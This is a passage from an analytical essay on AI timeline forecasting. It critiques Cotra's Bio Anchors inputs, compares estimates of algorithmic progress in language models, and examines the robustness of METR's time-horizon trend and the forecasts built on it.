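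Cotra did test other settings. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* lists her probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive ones. But because each scenario changes several inputs at once, the three results don't show which input is responsible for the spread. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress alone from 1.3x to 3x a year, with no limit on total progress, adds 6.5 OOM over 18 years. The medians of the medium- and long-horizon anchors, whose relative merits readers debated at length, are only 3.5 OOM apart.

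Hobbhahn made a related criticism in 2022, arguing that the model was overconfident because it used single values for price trends and algorithmic efficiency. Alexander thinks that using distributions instead might have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input. The distribution would have shown this only if it was wide enough. Cotra's range of 1.2x to 1.4x would have changed the 12 OOM example only from 18.9 to 17.1 years, while Erdil and Besiroglu's interval gives a range of about 7.6 to 17 years.

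### One bad number or a bad method

Alexander defends most of Cotra's framework. He argues that AI progress since 2020 has come from more compute, that effective compute has been a useful measure, and that the strange anchors roughly cancelled out. He thinks correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, and concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". The growth calculations partly support this. Algorithmic progress was the largest single error in the growth rate, but a median near 2030 also requires removing Cotra's limits on algorithmic gains, along with faster growth in physical compute, a lower compute requirement, or both.

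Before the newer estimates appeared, the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate forecast based its algorithmic trend on one paper about ImageNet classifiers, and that she had spent her time on the wrong things. He mainly objected to the assumption that Moore's law would continue, which Alexander thinks turned out to matter little. His general warning was still sound, because readers of a long report can miss how much depends on a few quick guesses.

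Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that not knowing any one important fact can be enough to ruin such a forecast. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the compute estimates irrelevant. Alexander replied that this had not happened, though he granted that Yudkowsky was right to expect a date earlier than the 2050s.

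A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong sided with Yudkowsky. Its author accepted that a chain of rough guesses can work when each is within about a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel. But the author saw no assurance that the brain and evolution estimates were that accurate, and argued that averaging unsound estimates doesn't produce a sound one. The author also argued that much recent progress came from letting models reason for longer before they answer, which Cotra's training-compute trend did not include. Alexander considers that change too small to matter over 12 orders of magnitude. Neither side measured how much it would move the forecast date.

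Another commenter suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had used a faster algorithmic rate, she might have changed something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander answered that Hernandez and Brown had done the only study of its kind at the time, so Cotra had little freedom to choose a different rate. He added that even rounding their number the other way would have left the forecast far too late. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update, which brought her median forward to 2040, listed about five changes, none of which was simply a faster algorithmic rate.

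The list of changes shows that the model had many adjustable inputs, but not that Cotra adjusted them to fit a conclusion. She was also less constrained on algorithmic progress than Alexander suggests, since the same paper reported a six-month halving time for translation. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through her spreadsheet, replacing the values he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked him why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both accounts are compatible with a framework that makes disagreements explicit but produces a date that depends on the inputs.

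Karnofsky gave the forecast a more modest role in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where the anchors help to rule out extreme views and the exact median matters less. This is a better use of uncertain estimates, but a bound still depends on the growth rates that turn compute into years. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Nobody yet knows whether that median is right, but the growth rates behind Cotra's estimate have already proved too low.

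## Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

Alexander and Crox corrected Bio Anchors using a rate of algorithmic progress of 3x a year, taken from Epoch AI. That rate is based mainly on one statistical study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. They had data on 231 models, whereas Hernandez and Brown had drawn their trend from six. Other researchers have since published rates from 1.6x to about 60x a year.

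### An eight-month halving time

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text. They kept the 231 for which they knew the publication date, the model size, the amount of training text and the test score. They then took the Chinchilla loss formula and let every parameter and every token count for more as the years passed:

L = E + A/(N·e^(gY))^α + B/(D·e^(hY))^β

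Here Y is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Because compute is roughly 6ND, better algorithms alone make effective compute grow at the rate g + h, so the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.4x). Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, but the interval widens to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6x to 256x a year. The choice of formula adds a lot of uncertainty, nearly all of it on the fast side. Epoch AI reports that when the team recalculated the interval with updated data, it ran from 1.5x to 64x a year, with the central estimate unchanged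 at 3x.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend and calculated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same total for 2012 to 2023, but with a halving time of 7.8 months, algorithms would have become about 120,000 times more efficient over that longer period.

No comparison in the dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Observing one would have required training an early design with an enormous amount of compute. Ho and colleagues warned that some innovations may help only at large scale and others may stop helping there. They also tested formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these predicted the held-out models almost as well as their preferred formula. The data therefore don't show whether better algorithms multiply compute by a fixed factor or by one that grows with scale.

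Forecasters adopted the rounded figure of 3x, as *From AGI to ASI* and Crox did. According to Epoch AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson pointed out that the figure also underlies estimates of whether automated AI research would set off runaway progress. Gundlach and colleagues say two more forecasts, the AI 2027 scenario and Epoch's GATE model, assume smooth exponential gains in efficiency regardless of compute.

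### When better algorithms go with larger runs

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how estimates can be biased when they assume that every laboratory has equally good algorithms. Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those choices are related to algorithm quality, the estimated effect of compute will be wrong, and so will the remaining improvement attributed to algorithms.

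A small example shows the effect. Suppose that algorithms and compute each improve by 0.5 OOM (3.2x) a year, and that we observe two laboratories in 2019 and again in 2023. Both times, laboratory A uses ten times as much compute as laboratory B. Let one point of performance be what a tenfold increase in effective compute buys. Average performance then rises by 4 points in four years, 2 from compute and 2 from algorithms. The fit learns the value of compute by comparing A with B:

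| A's algorithms | A's lead over B | Credited to compute | Left for algorithms | Estimated progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as B's | 1 point | 2 points | 2 points | 3.2x a year |
| 0.5 OOM better | 1.5 points | 3 points | 1 point | 1.5x a year |
| 0.5 OOM worse | 0.5 points | 1 point | 3 points | 32x a year |

In the second row, the fit attributes A's whole lead to its larger run, so it overrates compute and underrates algorithmic progress. In the third row, A's weaker algorithms offset part of the gain from its compute, so the fit underrates compute and overrates algorithmic progress. The last column is the points left for algorithms divided by A's lead, which converts them back into OOM of compute, and then divided by four years.

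Whitfill argues that the estimate could be too low if the companies with the most data also have the best engineers, or too high if companies with superior algorithms can lead without huge runs. He simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. When the true improvement in data efficiency was 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% for a correlation of 0.5 and 93% for a correlation of −0.5. He adds that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

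Whitfill's only evidence on the size of the real bias is a comparison of exponents. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the data exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is a ratio with β in the denominator, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the rate was overstated ninefold. Correcting for that would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, or progress of 1.1x a year.

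This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The exponent of 0.37 applies only to the reducible loss, while the original study's preferred formula has no irreducible loss, so its exponent applies to the total. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, the total loss of a model with 100 million parameters and a billion training tokens responds to extra data as if the exponent were about 0.11. Measured against that value, the discrepancy is less than threefold. Leaving out the irreducible loss should also shrink the time trend in about the same proportion, so the halving time should stay roughly the same, as Ho and colleagues found. The objection still stands in principle, and more observations of the same kind wouldn't answer it. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers, rather than market competition, decide how much compute each algorithm gets.

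### Which improvements account for the gain

Gundlach and colleagues began their experiments with ablations. They undid one improvement at a time in a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, earlier in each layer gave a gain of 1.87x, and a better optimizer gave 1.67x. Three common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

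They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading language model design before the transformer appeared in 2017. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so improvements overlap, and a forecaster who multiplies published gains will overstate their combined effect.

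Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from the literature. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, give a gain of at most about 2x. Better ways of splitting text into tokens give 1.68x, and better data gives up to 3x. Even with these, most of the 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained.

To look for the rest, the team trained models of different sizes and compared how fast their losses fell with compute. A modern transformer and one without the post-2017 improvements had nearly the same slope, so those improvements gave about the same gain at every scale tested. The LSTM's slope was shallower, with a fitted exponent of 0.067 compared with 0.093 for the transformer, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9.

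If the LSTM's reducible loss is a·C^(−0.067) and the transformer's is b·C^(−0.093), the transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with C operations. The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows as C^0.28. On the fitted lines, it is about sevenfold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget the team uses for 2023.

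Here C is the LSTM's compute. Forecasters usually know the transformer's compute instead, and if C is defined that way, the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. The gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is then a few thousandfold, because an LSTM would need far more compute to match a transformer trained at that scale. The published totals for 2023 seem to use the transformer's compute. An efficiency gain quoted at a given scale needs to specify which model's compute defines the scale, since the choice here changes the answer by roughly a factor of ten.

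In the current release, the total gain for 2023 is 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352x, and the move from Kaplan's split of compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's contributes 3.7x. Together they account for 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only 7.2x (3.3x to 46x), about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on the same logarithmic measure. Their formula treated the transformer's advantage as a constant reduction in loss, so it could not capture a difference in how quickly loss falls with scale.

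When an algorithm's gain grows with scale, the yearly rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm it is compared with. In the first release of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new inventions. Efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap widens as compute grows. The rate is zero if the baseline is an ordinary transformer, since that gain stays at twofold.

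The correction to Bio Anchors shouldn't include the transformer's gain over LSTMs, because Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, which already included the transformer. Without that gain, the total by 2023 is only about 9.5x, some of which predates 2020, while three years at 3x a year would give 27x. The 9.5x leaves out better data and all improvements after a model's initial training, so it doesn't show that 3x a year was too fast. Still, a forecaster can't take a rate measured against 2012 designs and apply it unchanged to 2020 designs.

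### A total that halved between releases

The first release of the same paper put the total at 6,930-fold. The components show where the difference lies:

| Source of gain at 2023 compute | First release | Current release |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's split | 725x | 352x |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 3.7x |
| Other improvements | 2.6x | 2.6x |
| Total | 6,930x | 3,360x |

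The whole revision comes from the extrapolated gap between LSTMs and transformers. The clearest change in the experiments is that the team trained larger LSTMs, with up to 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million, which probably changed the fitted slope. Estimates within the range of the data changed little. At the lower of two loss thresholds, the transformer's advantage rose from 26-fold to 29-fold. The advantage far outside that range halved. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the ICML 2026 website still gives the older total of 6,930.

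The total changed more between the two releases than the printed intervals allow. The fitted exponents have intervals of about ±0.001. Raising one exponent and lowering the other to the ends of their intervals changes the total by a factor of about 1.8, less than the factor of 2.1 between the releases. The intervals also don't account for how the result might change with a different range of model sizes, better-tuned LSTMs, or a bend in either curve at higher compute.

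Gundlach and colleagues ran two more severe tests of this, each making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger. In the anchored test, the line's slope changes, but the line still passes through a point within the data. In the unanchored test, the constant in front of the power law stays fixed, which is equivalent to rotating the line around the point where compute equals one operation. The table gives the totals as yearly rates over 11 years.

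| Test | Gap 25% smaller | Gap 25% larger |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored | 485x (1.8x a year) | 35,860x (2.6x a year) |
| Unanchored | 17x (1.3x a year) | 2.16 million x (3.8x a year) |

The anchored range is more informative, because an unanchored line with a changed slope misses the observed losses by a wide margin, and nobody who had seen the data would propose it. The anchored range includes the 22,000 that the paper set out to explain, so the reconstruction is compatible with the earlier estimate. But even this range spans a factor of 74, which is too wide to confirm that estimate.

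A forecast date changes less than these totals do because it depends on the yearly rate. Halving the total from 6,930 to 3,360 lowers the rate only from 2.23x to 2.09x. If physical compute grows 5x a year, gaining 6 orders of magnitude in effective compute then takes 5.9 years instead of 5.7. Whether the underlying claim about scale is right matters more to a forecaster, and that claim depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the first release used LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP to infer gains at up to 10²³. The team also acknowledges that better settings for the LSTMs could narrow the gap.

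### Higher estimates and better data

Studies of recent models give much faster rates. Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI includes an analysis that Aaron Scher published in December 2025. Scher took a series of scores on a composite benchmark index and measured how fast the least compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores was 16x a year. An average using weights he chose himself was 57x, which he rounded to 60x. His overall guess was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

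The slopes behind these averages ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, and some were based on only two models. Ho gives an example of how such slopes can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is progress of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. More likely, xAI had used more compute than it needed to.

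Scher also measured how fast developers catch up with an existing capability, which may be faster than progress at the frontier. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires a larger model that already exists, so forecasters should be wary of using a catch-up rate to predict when the first system with a new ability will appear.

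Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is now 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, including improvements in later stages of training. He calls the evidence shoddy but thinks "several times a year" is well supported, partly because different approaches agree. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores much higher on MMLU, which implies 2x to 5x a year.

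Agreement between approaches can mislead, however. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources whose halving times are 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of them concern the compute needed to train a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one, whose decline the essay attributes mostly to distillation. The match is therefore largely a coincidence.

Progress of 10x a year would imply a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but their designs don't differ that much. Ho suspects that much of the rest comes from better training data. Patel and Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They picked published training recipes and public text datasets to represent the state of the art from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on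 fairly easy benchmarks.

Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57x a year, which is a third of the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among their ablations.

The 12x is much larger than Gundlach and colleagues' allowance for data, which was at most 3x and was left out of their total. The studies measured progress differently, so they don't contradict each other. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of text, which makes it hard to compare training collections, so they kept the training data constant. Patel and Han used benchmark scores, which allow that comparison, but the results depend on the benchmark. One large collection, the Pile, did worse than its predecessor, possibly because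 its legal opinions, patents and computer code don't help with everyday multiple-choice questions.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is below 3x. Small models miss any gains that appear only at scale, and their study left out synthetic data and newly written expert material. They think better model designs may matter mainly because they make very large runs possible, which an efficiency multiplier measured on small runs can't show. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Their result is good evidence that data drove progress in small models, but weaker evidence about frontier models.

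For a gap of 6 OOM and physical compute growing 5x a year, the estimates give these waiting times:

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress | Range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x | 6.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 1.8–2.6x | 5.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7x | 1.8–6.4x | 5.3 |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10x | 2–50x | 3.5 |
| Scher's guess | 20x | 2–200x | 3.0 |
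| Scher's weighted average | 57x | none | 2.4 |

The ranges are not comparable. The narrowest is one standard deviation either side of a measurement on small models, the second comes from the anchored test, and the widest are personal judgements. The rates differ by a factor of 36, but a forecaster's choice of row can move the date by only up to four years.

### If compute growth slows

While compute grows steadily, it makes little difference to a forecast whether algorithms improve with time or with scale, because both produce the same trend. The difference appears when compute growth slows. Suppose that algorithms have improved 3x a year while training compute grew 5x, and that compute growth then falls to 1.4x, the pace that *Slowdown After 2028* gives for a time when spending can no longer rise. A gap of 6 OOM would take this long to close:

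| Source of algorithmic progress | Compute grows 5x a year | Compute grows 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 5.1 years | 9.6 years |
| Half time, half compute | 5.1 years | 13.8 years |
| Compute only | 5.1 years | 24.4 years |

Gundlach's fits imply an exponent of 0.39, which is closest to the middle row. If compute grows 5x a year, the widening gap between LSTMs and transformers would contribute about 1.9x a year, a little over half of the 3x on a log scale. If compute grows 1.4x a year, the gap would contribute only 1.14x. None of that contribution counts in a forecast whose requirement is defined in terms of today's transformers.

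If the bias Whitfill identifies made algorithmic progress look too fast, a compute slowdown would also reduce progress more than the 3x rate suggests. Some gains attributed to algorithms would actually have come from compute, and those gains would shrink as compute growth slowed. If the bias made algorithmic progress look too slow, a slowdown would reduce progress less than the 3x rate suggests.

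Gains from data belong closer to the top row. Patel and Han measured them at a fixed budget, so developers could keep making them without larger training runs. But most of the collections they tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, which limits how much better they can get. Patel and Han leave open whether synthetic data can extend the supply. Under the higher estimates, a slowdown matters even less. If algorithms improve 10x a year whatever happens to compute, the gap closes in 5.2 years even at 1.4x compute growth.

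In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Tillman argues that the importance of scale-dependent algorithms is moderate evidence that attempts to restrict algorithmic progress will fail if compute is left unrestricted. A developer with a growing supply of chips keeps gaining from algorithms that everyone already knows. Tillman considers the importance of these algorithms only weak evidence against extrapolating past progress, and thinks it could support an argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve themselves ever faster without needing more chips.

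Ho has also weighed both sides of that argument for Epoch AI. Earlier estimates of the return to research compare growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, and many of them assumed that efficiency grows 3x a year. Replacing 3x with 10x roughly doubles the estimated return, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely. But if much of the past gain came from larger training runs, these estimates include progress that compute made possible, not just progress from research effort. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, though he doesn't rule it out. He also notes that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if algorithms improve only with scale.

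## METR's time-horizon trend and the forecasts built on it

A forecaster who extrapolates compute and algorithmic efficiency still has to guess how much of each the target ability requires. Extrapolating ability itself seems to avoid that guess. The best-known trend in ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

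METR's trend runs over calendar time and contains no compute figures, but forecasters convert it to compute. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to take over a company's coding, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group relied heavily on the METR trend, which its spring forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), calls "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

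### From pass rates to a doubling time

METR gives each model a set of automatically graded tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a length, t, which is the time a human expert needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, a researcher estimates the length.

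METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Neither horizon measures how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

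A second fit is a straight line through the logarithm of h plotted against each model's release date, and its slope gives the doubling time. In the original data, the doubling time was 196 days, with an interval from 162 to 223. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the line and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

### New tasks and a faster trend

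In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the measurement. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, taking the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human completion times for only 5 of them. METR also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

The next table shows how the revision changed the trend. The last two columns give the time it would take to go from the roughly five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, to a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. That is just over five doublings.

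| Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year | Years to one month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Old or new | 196 days | 3.6x | 2.7 | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | Old | 165 days | 4.6x | 2.3 | March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9x | 1.8 | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | Old | 109 days | 10x | 1.5 | May 2027 |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days | 17x | 1.2 | February 2027 |

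Changing the first year of the fit moves the predicted date by up to a year and a half, compared with three to six months for changing the tasks. METR's revision doesn't establish which first year is right. A forecaster who quotes "the METR trend" has therefore already chosen a first year, and that choice can move the date more than the refit does.

The unchanged 196-day estimate is weaker confirmation than it looks. METR did not rerun any model from before 2023, so the new line is still fitted to the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those three points lie years before the others and largely determine the slope.

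The shorter fits changed because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR had also switched testing software, but the three models it ran on the new tasks with both systems had nearly the same horizons on each. METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different trends.

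The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days for models since 2023. That interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. METR kept most of the old tasks, so a shift this large is more surprising than the interval suggests.

### How much the curve matters

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the first of the two fits. Its code had included a penalty on β that made every curve too shallow. This pushed the far end of the strongest models' curves outwards and raised their 50% horizons. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Later that month a METR researcher tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results, mainly for Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon.

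The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail easy ones, and the fit accommodates those failures by flattening the whole curve. The researcher showed how large this effect can be by replacing Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this change only improved the model's record, it lowered the estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

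About a dozen alternatives, including other curve shapes and methods that assume no particular shape, gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Most were lower than METR's figure. To compare them, the researcher left out one family of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted results on the omitted family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests the data can't support a separate slope for each. This curve puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over eight hours.

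A few tasks can change the horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve does. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop comes from a handful of machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model is generally good at this type of problem, so METR's researcher attributes the difference to the small number of tasks.

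Task lengths are uncertain too. The researcher estimated that 80% of human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without a human attempt are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because errors of that size push some shorter tasks to the top of the list. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but the correction is an extrapolation, and the researcher could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

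All these changes affect the level of a horizon, so they shift a forecast date only modestly. The delays below assume the horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Source of uncertainty for Opus 4.6 | Factor | Effect on a date |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken penalty | up to 1.25 | 1.4 months |
| Choice of curve | 1.5 | 2.5 months |
| Private tasks only | 1.7 | 3.2 months |
| Errors in task lengths | 1.3–1.7 | 2–3 months |
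| Full 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 | 16 months |

An error that multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time. But these errors mostly affect the strongest models, so they also change the trend's slope, much as Kaplan's errors did by affecting the smallest models. The change is small. Measured only between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the doubling time is about 138 days with all tasks and 153 days with the lower private-task figure.

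An outside reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It carried the uncertainty in human times through both fits and included people's failed attempts. These changes moved individual horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, it would have understated the length of those tasks in particular, and the slope would be wrong.

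### Past the end of the scale

By early 2026 the leading models could complete most of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. No task in it was longer than 30 hours, so METR had little data to fit the long-task end of the curve for a model like Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein as telling readers that "extremely noisy" was meant literally, and concludes that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

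Despite this noise, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, made a forecast on 14 January 2026 for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was then 12 hours, and the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year.

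On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They cover tasks far longer than the old ones and some that require more judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days), which is equivalent to 10x growth a year.

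A work week is about 40 hours, which allows a rough test of the January fits. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, one year of growth gives 19 hours at a doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours at 131 days and 92 hours at 89 days. The middle fit was closest. This is weak evidence because the comparison mixes two sets of tasks, but it suggests that the acceleration after 2023 was real and that the steepest fit overstated it. Cotra's January range was also more accurate than her revision. Forty hours is her original 80th percentile and less than half of her later guess, which she based largely on one model with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

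The longer horizon applies to tasks with a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics have long doubted that the horizon describes ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticized the contrived tasks and the small, biased sample of human testers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on that work is therefore around three hours at most, less than a tenth of METR's work week.

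A constant tenfold gap would delay any milestone by 3.3 doublings, or 1.2 years at 131 days per doubling. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's figures look less discouraging at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long, so their horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

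### What moved the AI Futures dates

The milestone that the AI Futures Project forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid 2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. It would be easy to read this as the effect of METR's refit, but the AI Futures Project lists several changes that it made together:

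- It switched to METR's version 1.1.
- It added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to the data.
- It shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple extrapolation gives an idea of the relative sizes. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes and counts a year of work as about 2,000 hours.

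| Doubling time | Wait for a three-year horizon | Wait for a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 5.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 4 months | 4.1 years | 3.6 years |

Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier because his model lets growth speed up. In the simple version, the shorter doubling time alone brings the date forward by 1.5 years, the lower requirement alone by about 0.7, and both together by 2.1.

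The refit can explain much of the first change. With new tasks and no new models, METR's doubling time since 2023 had fallen from 5.4 months to 4.3, which is close to the change both forecasters made. A doubling time of 4.3 months would account for at most 1.2 of the 2.1 years, since the group also attributes the change to the new models and its own further analysis of the data. The impression Opus 4.6 made affected Kokotajlo's forecast more than its measured horizon did. That horizon was about 0.6 doublings ahead of the 131-day trend, a lead of less than three months, but he responded to the model by removing 1.6 doublings from the distance.

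Lifland's median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, even though he shortened his doubling time by less and the group lists no change to his requirement. His date was further off, and a change in growth rate shifts distant dates more.

The required task length is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Choosing it means guessing how capable an AI must be, which using a capability trend had seemed to avoid. No measurement shows that an AI able to do a year-long task could replace a company's programmers, and by August Lifland and colleagues were calling it unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which can change the forecast date greatly. They added two further methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue.

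### A predicted plateau

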